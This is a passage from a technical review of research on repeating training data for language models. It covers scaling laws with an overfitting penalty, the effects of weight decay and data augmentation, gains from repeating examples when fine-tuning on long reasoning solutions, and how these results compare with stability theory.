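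Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added an explicit cost for repetition to a scaling law, which is a formula that predicts loss from model size and training data. Their simplest version, for N parameters, is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(Kn)^β + P · (K − 1) · N/n

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for training on new text. E is the minimum loss, and the next two terms are the loss added by a small model and by too few tokens. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token.

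Lovelace and colleagues fitted the first three terms to single-pass runs and then the penalty P to multi-pass runs. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. With the penalty, the law explained 95% of the variance among multi-pass runs, compared with 58% for the refitted formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. A version with three more constants, in which the penalty grows like (K − 1)^1.7, explained 99%.

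The table gives values of that longer version for 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, at two strengths of weight decay. The "new" columns give the predicted loss if every token were new.

| Passes | New, weight decay 0.1 | Repeated, weight decay 0.1 | New, weight decay 1.0 | Repeated, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 3.55 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
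| 4 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.18 |

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, training on repeated data gives a higher loss than training on new data, by about 0.005 after two passes, 0.135 after eight and 0.48 after sixteen. From eight passes to sixteen, this gap grows by more than longer training reduces the loss, so the loss on repeated data rises.

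These numbers come from fitted curves, so Lovelace and colleagues also trained the model that each formula predicts to be best for a fixed amount of data and computation. In one test, with 500 million unique tokens, the Chinchilla law (which treats repeated tokens as new) predicted that 700 million parameters and ten passes would be best. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the law with the penalty gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The trained models had perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7, respectively. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

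Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants for new data, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from another group's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variance in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs. With refitted constants, the same formula also favoured larger models and fewer passes.

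### Model size and training recipe

In Chai and Xiong's experiments, larger models tolerated less repetition when the amount of unique data was fixed, but about the same amount when the data grew in proportion to model size. The excess loss over a streamed run depended almost entirely on (K − 1)N/n, the quantity used in Lovelace and colleagues' simplest penalty. With 1 billion unique tokens for every model, the loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of passes over web text stayed near four for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

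The exact best number of passes does not carry over from one training recipe to another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens and reached the lowest loss, 4.015, after 16 passes. Chai and Xiong's fit for the best number of passes gives only three to five. Chai and Xiong trained with the Muon optimizer and no weight decay, and reduced the step size at the end of every run. Chen and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, with light weight decay, and measured the loss while the step size was still constant.

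The order of the data can matter even when the model sees each chunk the same number of times. Chai and Xiong compared complete passes over the data with repeating each chunk K times before moving on to the next. Consecutive repetition raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while reshuffling the chunks for each pass changed it by less than 0.01. Consecutive repetition also nearly closed the gap between held-out and training loss, presumably because the model had forgotten the early chunks.

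The effect of repeating data also depends on the kind of text. In runs on 200 million tokens each, the loss of a model trained on computer code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum after 16 passes, while the loss of a model trained on books did not rise.

### Delaying the harm

In Lovelace and colleagues' simplest formula, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the penalty coefficient P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. In the table's example, strong weight decay gives worse results when training on new text but better results after 16 passes over the same text. It also raises the best number of passes from about 8 to about 13.

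Kim and colleagues had found a similar shift experimentally. With 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens, the best number of passes rose from 8 to 16 when they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.6, though they tested only powers of two for the number of passes. When they tuned weight decay for each model size, the loss fell with every increase in size up to 1.4 billion parameters, and that largest model matched what standard settings would achieve with about twice as much data. Their fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 as model size grows, but this is an extrapolation from four sizes.

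Averaging the predictions of several models helped further. Together, three 300-million-parameter models beat that limit of 3.43. In large groups, the best members usually trained for twice as many passes as the best single model, with half the weight decay. Some overfitting in each member may therefore be useful, perhaps because the members make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues had no streamed run, so their results do not measure how much worse it is to reuse text than to train on new text. They also used the same order in every pass, which is single-shuffle training.

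Another approach is to change the examples slightly on each pass. Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones and still trained the model to predict the original text. This moved the lowest loss from pass 16 to pass 28 and reduced it from 4.015 to 3.841. The best combination of changes reached 3.805 by replacing fewer tokens with random ones, training on some sequences backwards, and sometimes predicting a token further ahead than the next one.

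Chai and Xiong instead split the same text into different tokens on each pass. This lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte after 16 passes but raised it by 0.010 after four. Like strong weight decay, it is only worth using when training makes many passes over the data.

### Fine-tuning on long reasoning examples

Repetition looks much better in fine-tuning on long worked solutions. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on solutions that can run to thousands of tokens. Every run in the table below made 51,200 updates, each on one example. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

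| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the test, after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200 examples. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the step size that worked best for the single pass, so the tuning did not favour repetition. Scores stopped improving once the models could predict nearly every token of their training examples, and the smallest model then got much worse.

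The validation loss kept rising while accuracy improved. Part of the explanation is that an unfinished answer scores nothing. After one pass, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Repetition may therefore have taught the model to finish long solutions, which may not require many different examples. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which fits this explanation. Kopiczko and colleagues still consider the cause an open problem.

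The result and the pretraining experiments use different measures, so they do not conflict. Excess-risk theorems apply to the loss that SGD minimizes, so a bound on next-token loss implies little about the share of problems solved.

### Comparison with the theory

In the constructed convex problems, a second pass with the usual step size can cause harm that does not shrink as n grows. In the language-model experiments, though, a second pass is nearly as good as new text, and harm builds up over several more passes. This gradual harm resembles what happens in least squares, where each pass fits a little more of the noise.

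Larger data sets also allow more passes, as in the least-squares theory. The non-convex stability theorem similarly lets the number of passes grow with n, but only for rapidly shrinking steps.

The benefit of weight decay is qualitatively consistent with the stability bounds for strongly convex losses, which stop growing as the number of passes increases. But the mechanism may be different, because weight decay made networks more sensitive in the experiments that changed a single weight.

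Closer numerical agreement between these experiments and the theorems would mean little. The language-model studies used Adam, AdamW or Muon, while most of the theorems cover plain SGD. The losses are not convex, and consecutive tokens are not independent draws from a distribution. Most of these models are also far smaller than the leading language models.

None of these studies swapped an example and retrained, so none measured stability directly. They do give some indirect evidence, because the expected gap between held-out and training loss equals the average effect of a swap if we treat whole documents as independent examples. When held-out loss rises while training loss falls, that average effect is growing, and the uniform stability bound ε must be at least as large as that effect.
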